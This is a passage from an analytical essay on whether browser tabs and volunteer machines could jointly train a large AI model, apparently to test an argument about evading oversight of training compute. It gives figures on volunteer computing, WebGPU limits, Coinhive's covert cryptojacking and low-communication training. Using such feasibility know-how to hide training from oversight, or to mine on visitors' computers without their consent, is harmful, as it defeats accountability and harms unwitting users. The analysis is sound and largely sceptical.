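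The assumed speeds are deliberately low. Zimmerman and colleagues note that a GTX 980, a graphics card from 2014, can reach 5 teraFLOP/s before conversion, three times what they assume. A core in a good desktop processor from 2013 can reach 0.046 teraFLOP/s, nearly four times what they assume. The real pool may therefore have been a few times faster than they estimated. Even if every device ran at these higher speeds, graphics cards would still have supplied 93 per cent of the total.

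At the peak of the surge, ordinary processors supplied about 60 petaFLOP/s on the project's own assumptions. The idea of a browser pool often starts from their spare cycles, but a pool that used only these processors would need more than five years to perform 10^25 FLOP, even with every core running all the time. How well a web page can use volunteers' graphics chips therefore matters far more than the number of idle processors.

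### When the servers could not keep up

Volunteers' machines sit idle when a project's servers can't hand out work fast enough. In April 2020, a volunteer in the *Over 2 exaflops!* thread complained that Folding@home's servers seemed unable to hand out more than about 130,000 work units an hour, and guessed that the pool needed over 400,000. The 25 March count included about a million processors and graphics cards. At 130,000 units an hour, each would have received a new unit roughly every eight hours, so a fast card that finished in one hour would have been idle for the next seven.

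Folding@home needed help from technology companies to expand its servers. It thanked Amazon's cloud division AWS, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Cisco, VMware and the antivirus company Avast, among others. A project trying to avoid cloud companies would have to get its server capacity elsewhere.

SETI@home ran into the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its team started with three desktop computers as servers, but the volunteers quickly overwhelmed them, and the team eventually needed about 20 dedicated machines. The work units also filled the research centre's 100-megabit internet connection, so the team had to rent one ten times as fast. Running a volunteer project is still cheap compared with buying the computing. Anderson estimated that a project typically costs around $100,000 a year for a few servers and a part-time administrator, while the volunteers pay for their own hardware and electricity.

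### How long machines stay

Churn, meaning the joining, pausing and leaving of machines, is a normal part of volunteer computing. Anderson and Fedak studied about 332,000 computers that had completed work for SETI@home in the two weeks before 10 February 2006. They also found that computers that disappeared from the project had stayed for an average of 91 days. At that rate, SETI@home would have needed about 3,600 new computers a day to keep its numbers steady. New arrivals jumped whenever the project was in the news.

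The true average was probably longer than 91 days. The measurement left out computers that were still active, many of them long-running, and counted a computer as new if its owner reset the program. A later study, *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010), used SETI@home data on 2.7 million computers over five years. If that was nearly every computer in the project, and about 300,000 were active at any one time, the average stay was closer to seven months, though the pool still replaced itself about nine times over the five years.

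Most of the machines that stay are free only some of the time. Javadi, Kondo and colleagues recorded when the processors of about 230,000 SETI@home computers were free for volunteer work between April 2007 and January 2009 (*Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*). A computer that was switched on did not count as free if, for example, its owner was using it and had set the program to wait.

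The records contain 102 million uninterrupted sessions and 57,800 years of free processor time, so the average session lasted about five hours. Long sessions pull this average up. Among the machines the team analysed most closely, the longest 20 per cent of sessions supplied about 90 per cent of the free time.

The team looked for machines whose sessions started and stopped at random, with no trend or daily pattern. It found 35,686, about 21 per cent of the machines with enough data to test, and sorted them into six groups. The averages below come from the paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

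| Machines in group | Average free session | Average gap | Share of time free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,494 | 4.6 hours | 13.2 hours | 26% |
| 3,348 | 15.6 hours | 11.9 hours | 57% |
| 3,328 | 30.5 hours | 11.9 hours | 72% |
| 3,863 | 51.7 hours | 11.4 hours | 82% |
| 1,516 | 90.2 hours | 17.4 hours | 84% |
| 137 | 132.7 hours | 12.2 hours | 92% |

Two-thirds of these machines were free only about a quarter of the time, and they supplied about a third of the total free time. The rest came from a minority that ran for most of the day, often for days on end. Javadi and colleagues found that the groups did not match whether computers were at home, work or school, or their time zones or processor speeds, so nothing obvious identified the reliable machines in advance.

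The figures for whole pools are higher. Anderson and Fedak found that the program ran 81 per cent of the time on the average computer and had permission to compute for 84 per cent of that time, so it could compute 68 per cent of the time overall. Anderson put average availability at 65 per cent in 2011, and later at about 60 per cent for desktop machines and 40 per cent for mobile devices.

Availability of 60 per cent is good enough if each machine works alone, because a project can recruit more machines. It is much worse for a job that needs particular machines at the same time. If ten computers are each available 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten are available together only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

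### From raw speed to useful speed

Anderson and Fedak combined these losses into one estimate. They started with the measured speed of all the processors, 535 teraFLOP/s, and multiplied it by five fractions:

- 0.81 for the time the program was running
- 0.84 for the part of that time when it could compute
- 0.90 for processor time lost to other programs
- 0.50 for checking every result with a second computer
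- 0.92 for time that volunteers gave to other projects.

The product is 0.28, which leaves about 150 teraFLOP/s of useful work. They call this SETI@home's potential speed. Their conclusion gives the sustained speed as 95.5 teraFLOP/s, or 18 per cent of the starting figure. The lower speed is closer to the 100 teraFLOP/s that Korpela and colleagues report for 2006.

The starting figure was a benchmark result, so it already accounted for some of the gap between a chip's advertised speed and its speed in practice. Estimating a browser pool's speed by multiplying the number of visitors by their devices' peak speed would ignore that gap and all five of these losses.

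### Unequal machines and unequal volunteers

The computers in a volunteer pool differ far more than those in a datacentre. In 2006, the average SETI@home machine had 819 megabytes of memory, and a quarter had two or more processors. By the time of Anderson's later paper, the average device in a volunteer project had 11.4 gigabytes of memory. About 85 per cent of the desktops and laptops ran Windows, 7 per cent were Macs and 7 per cent ran Linux. SETI@home maintained 86 versions of its programs to suit different combinations of hardware and software.

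Speeds varied widely even with software written for each type of machine. Korpela and colleagues report that the slowest of SETI@home's main Windows programs for graphics chips typically took 34 minutes to finish a work unit, while the most common one took nine. This did the project no harm, because slow machines just returned fewer results. In a job where every machine had to finish a step before any could begin the next, the fast ones would have spent most of their time waiting.

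Android devices supplied only 0.4 per cent of SETI@home's computing, although Anderson counted about 10 billion mobile devices and expected their total capacity to match that of home computers soon. BOINC runs on phones only when they are fully charged and plugged in, and it sends data only over Wi-Fi. A phone that met these conditions mainly at night would have little time to contribute.

A small number of volunteers also supply a disproportionate share of the machines. In Anderson and Fedak's data, about 1 per cent of users had more than ten computers each, and together they owned 14 per cent of the pool. The two largest users had 2,987 and 1,783 computers. About a quarter of the computers whose owners gave a location were at work or school. A project that appealed only to people with a laptop at home would miss some of the most useful contributors.

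More recent rankings show the same concentration. A number theory project at Arizona State University ranks its volunteers' computers by recent work, measured in BOINC credit. In the university's *Top computers* (2026), the computer in 20th place had an average credit of about 311,000 in June. The university listed the one in 800th place at about 12,000 two months earlier. The first was therefore doing roughly 26 times as much work as the second, even though the second was a decent desktop with a modern graphics card.

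Folding@home is also still running, and a small group of enthusiasts does much of the work. A hobbyist thread, *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), tracks a team of about 40 active members that ranked sixth or seventh in the project for daily output. Such enthusiasts choose their hardware for Folding@home and leave it on. A web page that attracts millions of casual visitors might recruit very few people like this.

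### Why the same work goes out twice

To catch faulty chips and cheats, volunteer projects send the same work unit to two computers, which cuts their useful speed by at least half. Different processors and software libraries round numbers differently, so two computers can do the work correctly and still return slightly different results. SETI@home treated two answers as the same if their frequencies agreed to within 0.1 hertz and their power to within 1 per cent.

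In some simulations, however, a tiny rounding difference grows until the two results no longer resemble each other. For these, BOINC can restrict the second copy of a job to computers similar enough to produce an identical result. Depending on the project, this can mean the same operating system and processor manufacturer, or the same processor model.

Machines with a good record can skip most of this duplication, as SETI@home's did. BOINC's server counts each computer's consecutive confirmed results. Once the count passes a set level, the server accepts some of that computer's results without having a second machine repeat the work, and it checks fewer of them as the count rises. The server keeps a separate count for each version of the program, because a computer can have a reliable processor and a faulty graphics chip.

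This saving depends on machines staying long enough to build up a record. A computer that joins for an hour and never returns may not complete enough work units to be trusted. If most of a browser pool consisted of such computers, the project would have to duplicate nearly all of their work or accept a higher risk of errors.

Projects must also watch for cheats who guess the answer. If a task is to test whether a large number is prime, the answer is nearly always no, so a cheat who always says no will usually match a computer that ran the test. Anderson's solution is to make the program also return some intermediate results, which only a machine that has done the calculation can supply.

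### Why these jobs suited volunteers

SETI@home and Folding@home could tolerate all this because of the kind of work they did. SETI@home's work units were independent and contained little data for the amount of calculation they required. Each held about a million four-bit samples, or roughly half a megabyte. Even a graphics chip that finished one in nine minutes needed only about 8 kilobits a second on average, less than an old telephone modem could carry.

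Anderson and Fedak argued that volunteers could handle jobs with much more data. They calculated that a 1 gigaFLOP/s computer (10^9 FLOP/s) with a 1-megabit connection could take in 450 megabytes per hour of processing before the connection slowed it down. On their figures, SETI@home's pool could still have supplied tens or hundreds of teraFLOP/s to jobs that needed 100 or even 1,000 megabytes for the same amount of work. They also warned that so many full connections could overload the project's servers and parts of the internet.

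That argument has become weaker because chips have improved faster than home connections. A graphics card that runs at 10 teraFLOP/s on a 100-megabit connection calculates 10,000 times as fast as the computer in their example but downloads only 100 times as fast. For the same amount of calculation, it can therefore download only 4.5 megabytes before the network becomes the limit. The argument also concerned data that volunteers downloaded from a server. BOINC did not let volunteers' computers exchange results directly, and Anderson and Fedak listed direct exchange as future work.

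Deadlines were loose as well. SETI@home searched existing recordings, so a result that arrived a week late was still useful. Some BOINC projects have jobs that take weeks or months on one computer, and volunteers often leave before these finish. BOINC lets such jobs send back partial results as they run, so not all of the machine's work is lost when a volunteer leaves.

Each moment in a protein simulation depends on the one before, so Folding@home's researchers split the work into a very large number of short, independent simulations from different starting points. They later combined these into a statistical map of the shapes a protein takes and how often it moves between them. Volunteers produced a total of 0.1 seconds of simulated protein movement this way, while most studies manage a few millionths of a second.

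Zimmerman and colleagues used volunteers' machines for only part of the job. To choose good starting points for simulating the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, they ran 22 simulations at a time on Microsoft's cloud and used the results to decide where the next 22 should begin. They repeated this for up to 22 rounds. Each round had to wait for the previous one to finish, so a few slow or missing volunteer machines could have delayed everything. They sent the volunteers the independent simulations that followed.

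## What a browser tab can contribute

At Folding@home's peak, graphics cards did about 90% of the computing, through a program that volunteers had installed. A browser pool has to reach graphics cards through a web page, so the third premise depends on how much of a device's speed a page can use and how long the page stays open. It also helps to know whether anyone has trained a model this way.

### How a page reaches the hardware

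People have tried to use browsers for heavy computing since the 1990s. *JSDoop and TensorFlow.js* (Morell, Camero and Alba, 2019) traces the early attempts to Java applets, small programs that ran only after the user installed a plug-in and clicked to start them. From 2007, researchers switched to JavaScript, the ordinary language of web pages, so a volunteer only had to visit a site. But JavaScript was then 20 to 200 times slower than the programming language C, and a page could not use several processor cores at once. Since about 2008, browsers have gained much faster JavaScript engines, background threads called web workers, and better access to the processor and graphics chip.

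WebAssembly is the fast way for a web page to use the visitor's processor. Developers write a program in a language such as C++ and convert it into compact, low-level code, which the browser turns into instructions for the visitor's processor. Web workers let this code use several cores without freezing the page. *WebLLM* (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses WebAssembly for the parts of a language model's work that don't suit a graphics chip, and describes WebAssembly's speed as close to that of an ordinary installed program.

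WebGPU is the equivalent for the graphics chip. A page supplies small programs called kernels and sends requests to run them on the chip, one operation at a time. The browser checks each request, translates it for the device's own graphics system (such as Metal on a Mac or DirectX on Windows) and passes it on. The same kernel can therefore run on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Apple and others.

Native code can use more of the chip than browser code can. NVIDIA's recent graphics cards have tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices and supply most of the cards' rated speed for AI. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, report that the WebGPU feature for using such circuits had not reached any stable browser release. WebGPU also lacked bf16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. Browsers also run safety checks that stop a kernel from reading memory outside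 its own data. In Levine and colleagues' tests, these checks slowed prompt processing by 14 to 23 per cent on average, and by up to 42 per cent on an NVIDIA RTX 5080.

### Limits on memory, time and connections

Browsers limit how much memory a tab can use, and the limit varies widely. Levine and colleagues found that Safari on iPhones allowed less than 500 megabytes. Training in 32-bit numbers usually takes at least 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the parameter, 4 for its gradient (the correction computed in the backward pass) and 8 for two running averages that the most common training method keeps. At that rate, 500 megabytes would hold about 30 million parameters, with no room for training text or intermediate results. INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, would need 160 gigabytes.

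Desktop browsers allow tabs more memory. In one of Levine and colleagues' tests, a memory leak pushed a tab to about 10 gigabytes before Safari shut it down. In *GenomeOcean Anywhere*, Yang and Liu (2026) ran compressed versions of a 15-billion-parameter DNA model in a single browser, though on a server with datacentre graphics chips. A volunteer's computer has much less memory. The average device in Anderson's count had 11.4 gigabytes in total, and its owner would want to use some of it. WebAssembly also cannot release memory until the tab closes, so a page that briefly needs a lot of memory keeps it until then.

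WebGPU sets a separate limit on buffers, the blocks of memory in which a page keeps data for the graphics chip. By default, the standard guarantees buffers of up to 256 megabytes, enough for about 67 million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers. A page can request bigger buffers if the hardware supports them, or split a model across several, so the limit is inconvenient but doesn't rule out larger models.

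Browsers also slow pages in background tabs, mainly by limiting how often their timers can fire. Web workers can usually continue a calculation, and Morell and colleagues expected their volunteers to keep browsing in other windows. Phones may suspend a page entirely when the owner switches to another app.

When a volunteer closes the tab, the project loses any work that the page has not yet sent back. JSDoop, a system built by Morell and colleagues, keeps each task in a queue on a server until a browser confirms that the task is finished. If the volunteer leaves or takes too long, the task goes to someone else, who starts it from scratch. Shorter tasks waste less work when this happens, but they need more communication. Morell and colleagues left measuring the effect of churn to later research.

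Yang and Liu dealt with browsers leaving by giving each part of their model to two browsers and using whichever answer arrived first. When they killed one browser mid-run, the output did not change and no later step took longer. Without duplication, a browser five times slower than the others more than doubled the waiting time, and duplication hid that delay too. But duplication uses two machines to do the work of one, much like the duplicate checks in older volunteer projects.

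A page also has few ways to communicate. It can exchange files with a web server and keep a two-way connection open to a server through the WebSocket protocol. To send data directly to another browser, it has to use WebRTC, a technology best known for video calls. *DISCO* (Vignoud, Rousset and colleagues, 2025) uses WebRTC so that browsers can train a model together without showing their updates to a server. A server still has to start each round and help the browsers find one another. Every browser in a round then connects to all the others, which takes 45 connections for 10 browsers and about 500,000 for 1,000.

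### How fast the code runs

Good measurements of sustained matrix arithmetic in WebAssembly on ordinary laptops are scarce, but we can estimate a range. For the low end, Maczan (2026) ran a language model with 494 million parameters on a Windows laptop's processor, using native code, and it generated 8.1 tokens per second (*Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors*). At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 8 gigaFLOP/s. This test understates what the processor could do in training. When a model generates one token at a time, the processor fetches each parameter from memory for just two operations, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. In training, it can use each parameter for many tokens per fetch.

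The high end assumes WebAssembly's vector instructions, which handle four 32-bit numbers at once. A core that runs at 3 gigahertz and completes four multiplications and four additions per cycle would reach 24 gigaFLOP/s, so four cores would reach about 100. Some newer cores can do more per cycle, but real programs rarely get near the theoretical maximum, and a thin laptop slows down as it heats up. A reasonable range for a laptop processor is therefore 10 to 100 gigaFLOP/s. The top of that range is about 3 per cent of the 3 teraFLOP/s peak that Anderson gave for a home computer.

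Graphics chips are faster, but tests of WebGPU have given different estimates of how much of their speed a web page can use. Ruan and colleagues had the most encouraging result. On an Apple M3 Max laptop, their browser software running in Chrome generated text at 71 per cent of the speed of its native counterpart with an 8-billion-parameter model and 80 per cent with a 3.8-billion-parameter one. Text generation depends heavily on memory speed, so this test would not reveal most of any gap in arithmetic speed between browser and native software.

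Maczan's result was much worse. On an RTX 5090, one of the fastest graphics cards for home computers, WebGPU software generated text at 11 to 12 per cent of the speed of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. The software ran on Dawn, the WebGPU code inside Chrome, but not in a browser tab. The WebGPU version also used 32-bit numbers while the CUDA version used 16-bit ones, so Maczan calls the gap unreliable. When both used 32-bit numbers, CUDA running on a laptop chip with about a sixth of the RTX 5090's computing power was 1.4 times as fast as WebGPU.

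Much of the delay came from overhead. Even after Maczan merged many of the model's operations, each token needed 564 of them, and each operation added about 95 microseconds of overhead. WebGPU caused roughly a third of this, and the surrounding Python software caused the rest. The choice of browser can matter even more. In Firefox, WebGPU alone added about 1,040 microseconds per operation, so 564 operations would add more than half a second per token. This overhead would slow training less, because training processes many tokens in each operation.

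Processing a prompt is a better guide to training than generating text, because the model processes hundreds of tokens at once. In Levine and colleagues' tests with 512-token prompts, native software was up to 10 times as fast as their WebGPU version on the RTX 5080. On an Apple M4 Pro, which has no tensor cores, native software was just over twice as fast. On an Intel card, the WebGPU version with safety checks off was 23 per cent faster than Intel's own software. The gap on NVIDIA cards would probably be wider in a browser tab, because the WebGPU version could use tensor cores only outside the browser, where all these tests ran.

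Levine and colleagues also tested 16 devices in real browsers, which suggests what a typical volunteer's machine could do. A middle group, which included an Apple M2 laptop and a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone, processed a median of 152 prompt tokens per second on a model with about 1.2 billion 16-bit parameters. That is roughly 0.4 teraFLOP/s, about an eighth of Anderson's peak for a home computer but four times the top of the range for a laptop processor. Better software might double it, since Ruan and colleagues' program processed prompts in the browser about twice as fast as Levine and colleagues' did. The slowest group, mostly phones, could not fit models much larger than half a billion parameters, except for one model that stored each parameter in about one bit.

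The highest speed comes from hardware that almost no volunteer owns. Yang and Liu reached 19 to 20 teraFLOP/s in Chrome on H100s, about 2 per cent of an H100's rated speed for AI. Their kernels added up results in 32-bit numbers and did not use the tensor cores. They measured this speed by sending 1,024 tokens at once through a single expert, one of the 192 interchangeable blocks that make up most of their model. When the model generated one token at a time, each layer's exchange with the browsers took about 3.3 milliseconds, and the graphics chip was computing for only 0.05 milliseconds of that.

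Yang and Liu ran a finished model (inference) rather than training one. They ran all the browsers on a server with H100s and simulated slow connections and devices. Adding browsers did not speed up text generation, because each token still passed through 24 layers in turn and used only two experts in each. With a simulated 40-millisecond delay per round trip, a token took 1.07 seconds, about ten times as long as with no added delay.

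### Models that people have trained in browsers

Browser training predates WebGPU, but the models have been small. *MLitB* (Meeds, Hendriks and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system, and DISCO is one of the most recent.

| Project | Date | Model | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLitB | 2014 | Recogniser of handwritten digits, with 16 image filters and one further layer | 32 lab computers, running up to 96 workers |
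| JSDoop | 2019 | Text predictor with two layers of 50 units, so tens of thousands of parameters | Up to 32 volunteers in a classroom |
| DistML.js | 2024 | ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters | Up to 16 workers, using iPhones |
| DISCO | 2025 | Several tasks, including handwritten digits, lung scans and a version of the language model GPT-2 | A public website that anyone can join |

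MLitB's server told each browser how long to compute, rather than how much work to do, and the browser sent back whatever it had finished. A phone processing a few examples per second could therefore contribute alongside a desktop processing hundreds. In a trial on a local network, total speed rose in proportion to the number of workers up to 64. Beyond that, the server could not keep up because all the workers sent in their results at the same moment. Meeds and colleagues also found that a browser began to struggle once a page held about 100 megabytes of data, a limit specific to the browsers of 2014.

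JSDoop's classroom trial shows that a project can gain speed by adding volunteers and still be slower than a single computer. Training took 5.4 minutes with 16 students' browsers and 2.5 minutes with 32. A single browser, with no tasks to hand out or results to collect, trained the same model in 0.9 minutes. Morell and colleagues point out that a larger model would benefit more from being divided. This one was so small that coordination took longer than the arithmetic. The single browser took 21.7 minutes and produced a worse model when it had to use batches of 8 examples instead of 128, to match the size of the volunteers' tasks, but nobody training on one computer would choose the smaller batches.

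DistML.js used a model hundreds of times larger, and communication took up most of the time. At every step, each phone downloaded the current parameters and uploaded its gradients. For 11 million parameters of 4 bytes each, that is about 44 megabytes in each direction, or 88 megabytes in total, close to the 90 megabytes that Hidaka and colleagues measured. With 16 phones, a step took 19 seconds, but computing took only 1.8 seconds of that. The 16 phones together were 2.4 times as fast as one. They shared a fast Wi-Fi network, which carried 606 megabits per second during the test.

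Training became unstable on an iPhone 13 Mini when the phone processed 128 small images at a time, probably because the browser ran short of graphics memory, so Hidaka and colleagues limited batches to 64 images. Devices also slowed slightly as they warmed up.

DISCO is easier to use than the earlier systems, but Vignoud and colleagues present it as a way for hospitals and other groups to train a model together without sharing private data. They therefore care more about who can take part than about total speed. Participants supply their own data and can send their updates through a server or directly to one another. Training pauses if too few of them are present.

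DISCO and DistML.js both reach the graphics chip through WebGL, an older browser technology for drawing 3D graphics that they adapt for matrix arithmetic. The WebGPU programs that reach the best speeds for browser inference are built to run finished models, not to train them. Vignoud and colleagues note that two of the most promising browser libraries, Transformers.js and ONNX Runtime Web, did not yet support training. Developers could add that support, since the backward pass used in training, like inference, consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

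### Browser mining as a natural experiment

The largest known browser pools mined cryptocurrency. Miners compete to find a number that gives a low enough result when it is combined with recent transactions and put through a scrambling function called a hash. The winner earns new coins. There is no shortcut, so miners try one number after another.

In 2017, a company called Coinhive began offering website owners a script that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on their visitors' processors. Coinhive kept 30 per cent of the proceeds and passed on the rest. Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, searched 138 million web domains and found mining code on fewer than 0.08 per cent of them. Coinhive supplied more than three-quarters of these sites. Its influence extended beyond its customers, since *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018), a survey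 of a million popular websites, found that almost all miners used WebAssembly code similar to Coinhive's.

Rüth and colleagues measured the pool's output by connecting to Coinhive's servers, recording the puzzles sent to browsers, and checking which ones matched new entries in Monero's public ledger. Coinhive was solving about 8.5 of the network's 720 puzzles a day, or 1.18 per cent, which implied that its browsers were computing about 5.5 million hashes per second. A browser could compute 20 to 100 per second, so the pool was equivalent to between 58,000 and 292,000 browsers mining continuously.

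Far more people than that must have visited the sites. *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues, 2020) estimates that more than 10 million people a month had browsers that mined without permission before Coinhive closed. If both estimates are about right, only 0.6 to 3 per cent of the people affected in a month were mining at any one moment. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources, but it shows that a web page needs a large audience to keep a modest number of machines busy. By contrast, the installed programs that Javadi and colleagues studied had free processor time for at least a quarter of the day.

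The length of a typical visit is hard to estimate. Varlioglu and colleagues cite research that mining earned more than advertising only if a visitor stayed longer than 5.53 minutes. They also observed that miners favoured free film sites, where people stay longer. Coinhive also ran a link service that made visitors mine before it sent them to the page they wanted. Rüth and colleagues calculated that an ordinary laptop could finish the mining for most of these links in less than 51 seconds.

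Hashes do not convert into FLOP, because hashing mostly involves integer operations and memory access. Suppose instead that 292,000 laptops had each spent the same time on matrix arithmetic at 100 gigaFLOP/s, the top of the estimated range for WebAssembly. Together they would have needed about 11 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, even if the work had divided perfectly.

*A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018) reports that browser mining typically happened without the visitor's consent or knowledge. Some site owners added the script deliberately, while others did not know that attackers had put it there. Coinhive also offered a version that asked for permission first, but Rüth and colleagues found it on far fewer sites than the version that didn't ask. The size of Coinhive's pool is therefore poor evidence of how many people would volunteer,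 and it may overstate the number because visitors typically weren't asked.

Visitors also had reasons to object. When Varlioglu and colleagues opened a film site that mined in the background, their test computer's processor sped up from 0.87 to 2.6 gigahertz and its temperature rose from 47°C to 85°C. Mining scripts often included a setting to limit processor use so visitors would be less likely to notice. An honest project could use the same setting to keep volunteers comfortable, but it would get less computing from each one.

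Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019, saying its business was no longer economically viable. Monero had lost up to 85 per cent of its value in a year, and a change to its software had made Coinhive's mining less profitable. Earnings were already low in mid-2018, when the whole pool made about $150,000 a month, or between 50 cents and $2.60 for each browser mining around the clock. *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser* (2018) found that advertising earned site owners more than mining did. Varlioglu and colleagues later checked 2,770 sites that had mined before the closure and found that 99 per cent had stopped. A volunteer project would not need to make a profit, but it would ask people to pay for electricity and put up with a hot laptop to make a very small contribution.

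Mining also suits browsers much better than training does. Coinhive's servers never had more than about 128 versions of the current puzzle in circulation, and tens of thousands of browsers could work on them by trying different numbers, without needing each other's results. A visitor who left after 30 seconds had still made hundreds of complete attempts. If one succeeded, the page only had to send back a short answer, which the server could check with a single hash. In DistML.js, by contrast, a browser had to exchange 90 megabytes at every step, and its next step depended on what all the others had sent.

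Monero's designers had also chosen a puzzle that needs a lot of memory and changes regularly, so that specialised mining chips would have little advantage over ordinary processors. Bitcoin's puzzle has no such protection. Programmers wrote a Bitcoin miner for browsers in 2011, but it could not compete with graphics cards and purpose-built chips, and Rüth and colleagues found only 31 copies across all the sites they searched. Training is closer to Bitcoin in this respect, because most of the work is matrix multiplication, which is what datacentre chips do best.

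## Why training is hard to divide among home machines

The fourth premise of the evasion argument is that home machines can divide a very large training run among themselves. Unlike Coinhive's miners, these machines would have to keep exchanging results, because each correction to the model builds on all the earlier ones.

### What happens in one training step

A training step starts with a batch, a set of texts from the training data. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss, a single number, measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which has one number for each parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update all the parameters, and the next step begins with the updated model.

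The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and independently runs the forward and backward passes on its own part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update, and none of them can start the next step until the average arrives. A gradient is as large as the model, however little text went into it, so a laptop that has processed one page has to send as much data as a datacentre that has processed a million pages.

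Model parallelism splits the model itself across machines. In pipeline parallelism, one machine holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and so on. In tensor parallelism, several machines share the arithmetic inside each layer. In models made up of experts, each machine can hold different experts. These methods reduce the memory each machine needs, but the machines have to exchange intermediate results during the forward and backward passes. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) notes that even the largest runs combine model and data parallelism, by splitting each copy of the model across a group of machines and using data parallelism between groups.

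### Eight days for one update

Epoch AI worked out how long plain data parallelism would take over home connections for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters. It assumed an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, which is typical for consumers, and 32 bits for each number. Every machine has to send its own gradient and receive the average:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

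DeepSeek-V3's developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 8 days per update, communication alone would take more than 5,000 years.

Recruiting more volunteers would not help. They would finish the arithmetic in each step sooner, but every machine would still have to send and receive a whole gradient. By the same calculation, home connections could handle a model of at most about 600 million parameters if each update had to finish within ten minutes.

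The example shows how much any remedy has to save, although nobody would train a model this way and no home computer could hold 671 billion parameters.

### Merging less often

The best-known remedy is to let the machines work alone for longer. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gave each replica its own share of the data and let it train for 500 steps without contact. The system then averaged the changes in the replicas' parameters and used the average to update a shared model. Each update also carried over part of the direction of earlier ones, a technique called momentum. Every replica then started again from the shared model.

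In a test of this method, eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model were merged into one with a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same data and compute reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. But a single replica that used the same compute to take eight times as many steps in a row reached 14.72, so dividing the work wasted some of the compute even though the merging went well.

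Longer intervals between merges save more communication but usually produce a worse model. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, merging every 1,000 steps rather than every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), going from 128 to 512 steps cut a language model's traffic to a quarter but raised perplexity by 3 per cent with two machines and 8 per cent with four.

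The effect of model size on this penalty is less clear. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that larger models lost less from infrequent merging. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite for an interval of 1,000 steps, which hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. Both findings could be right, since 1,000 steps is more than three times the longest interval tested in the first paper. An interval of a few hundred steps therefore has much better support than one of several thousand.

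In Epoch AI's example, merging every 500 steps would reduce the 5,000 years to about 11 years. But a browser device would take a long time to complete 500 steps. Each of Douillard and colleagues' replicas processed 512 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, which takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for a model of 250 million parameters. At 0.4 teraFLOP/s, the speed of the middle group of devices in Levine and colleagues' browser tests, each step would take 33 minutes, and the replica would be ready to merge after 11 days.

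A browser could take much smaller steps. If each step used one text of 2,048 tokens, it would last about eight seconds, and 500 steps would take a little over an hour. That is still a long time to keep a web page open, and if the visitor closes it after 40 minutes, the project loses the work that browser has done since the last merge. Low-communication training can work over slow connections, but it needs machines that keep running from one merge to the next.

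### Sending smaller updates

Another remedy is to send each number with fewer bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), a Google project, tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters, using a simple form of rounding. Cutting updates from 16 bits per number to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09 per cent, but cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent, and to 1 bit by 83 per cent.

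Machines can also send only part of each update, such as the largest changes. They usually store the rest and add it to a later update, so that small changes are eventually sent. INTELLECT-1's developers merged updates every 100 steps and used 8 bits per number. Epoch AI estimates that using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would in theory have let them train a model eight times as large over the same connections.

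Machines can also communicate while training continues. Google's team divided its models into 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step in the background. This spreads the traffic evenly, and the chips don't have to stop and wait for it.

Together these methods greatly reduce the bandwidth that training needs. Decoupled DiLoCo gives estimates for a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight datacentres, with steps of five seconds. To keep the chips computing 90 per cent of the time, data parallelism needs 37 gigabits per second. The paper's own method with 4-bit updates needs 0.15 gigabits per second, which is two and a half times Epoch AI's figure for home upload speed.

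Larger models are harder to divide among home machines. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, a model of DeepSeek-V3's size needed 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. Merging the machines' results only every 300 steps reduced that to 1.7 gigabits per second, still 28 times a home upload speed. However, they assumed hardware that could finish a step in 20 seconds. Slower machines would need less bandwidth because each step takes them longer.

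If Epoch AI's hypothetical volunteers merged their results every 500 steps and sent 4 bits per number instead of 32, their communication would take about 16 months rather than 5,000 years. They could also do some of it while computing. Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth will not limit internet training any time soon, although many of these techniques have not been tested at scale or in combination. The arithmetic supports that view for machines that can hold the whole model.

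### When the model does not fit in a tab

At 16 bytes per parameter, a tab with 4 gigabytes of memory can train at most 250 million parameters. A single copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 10.7 terabytes, or nearly 2,700 such tabs.

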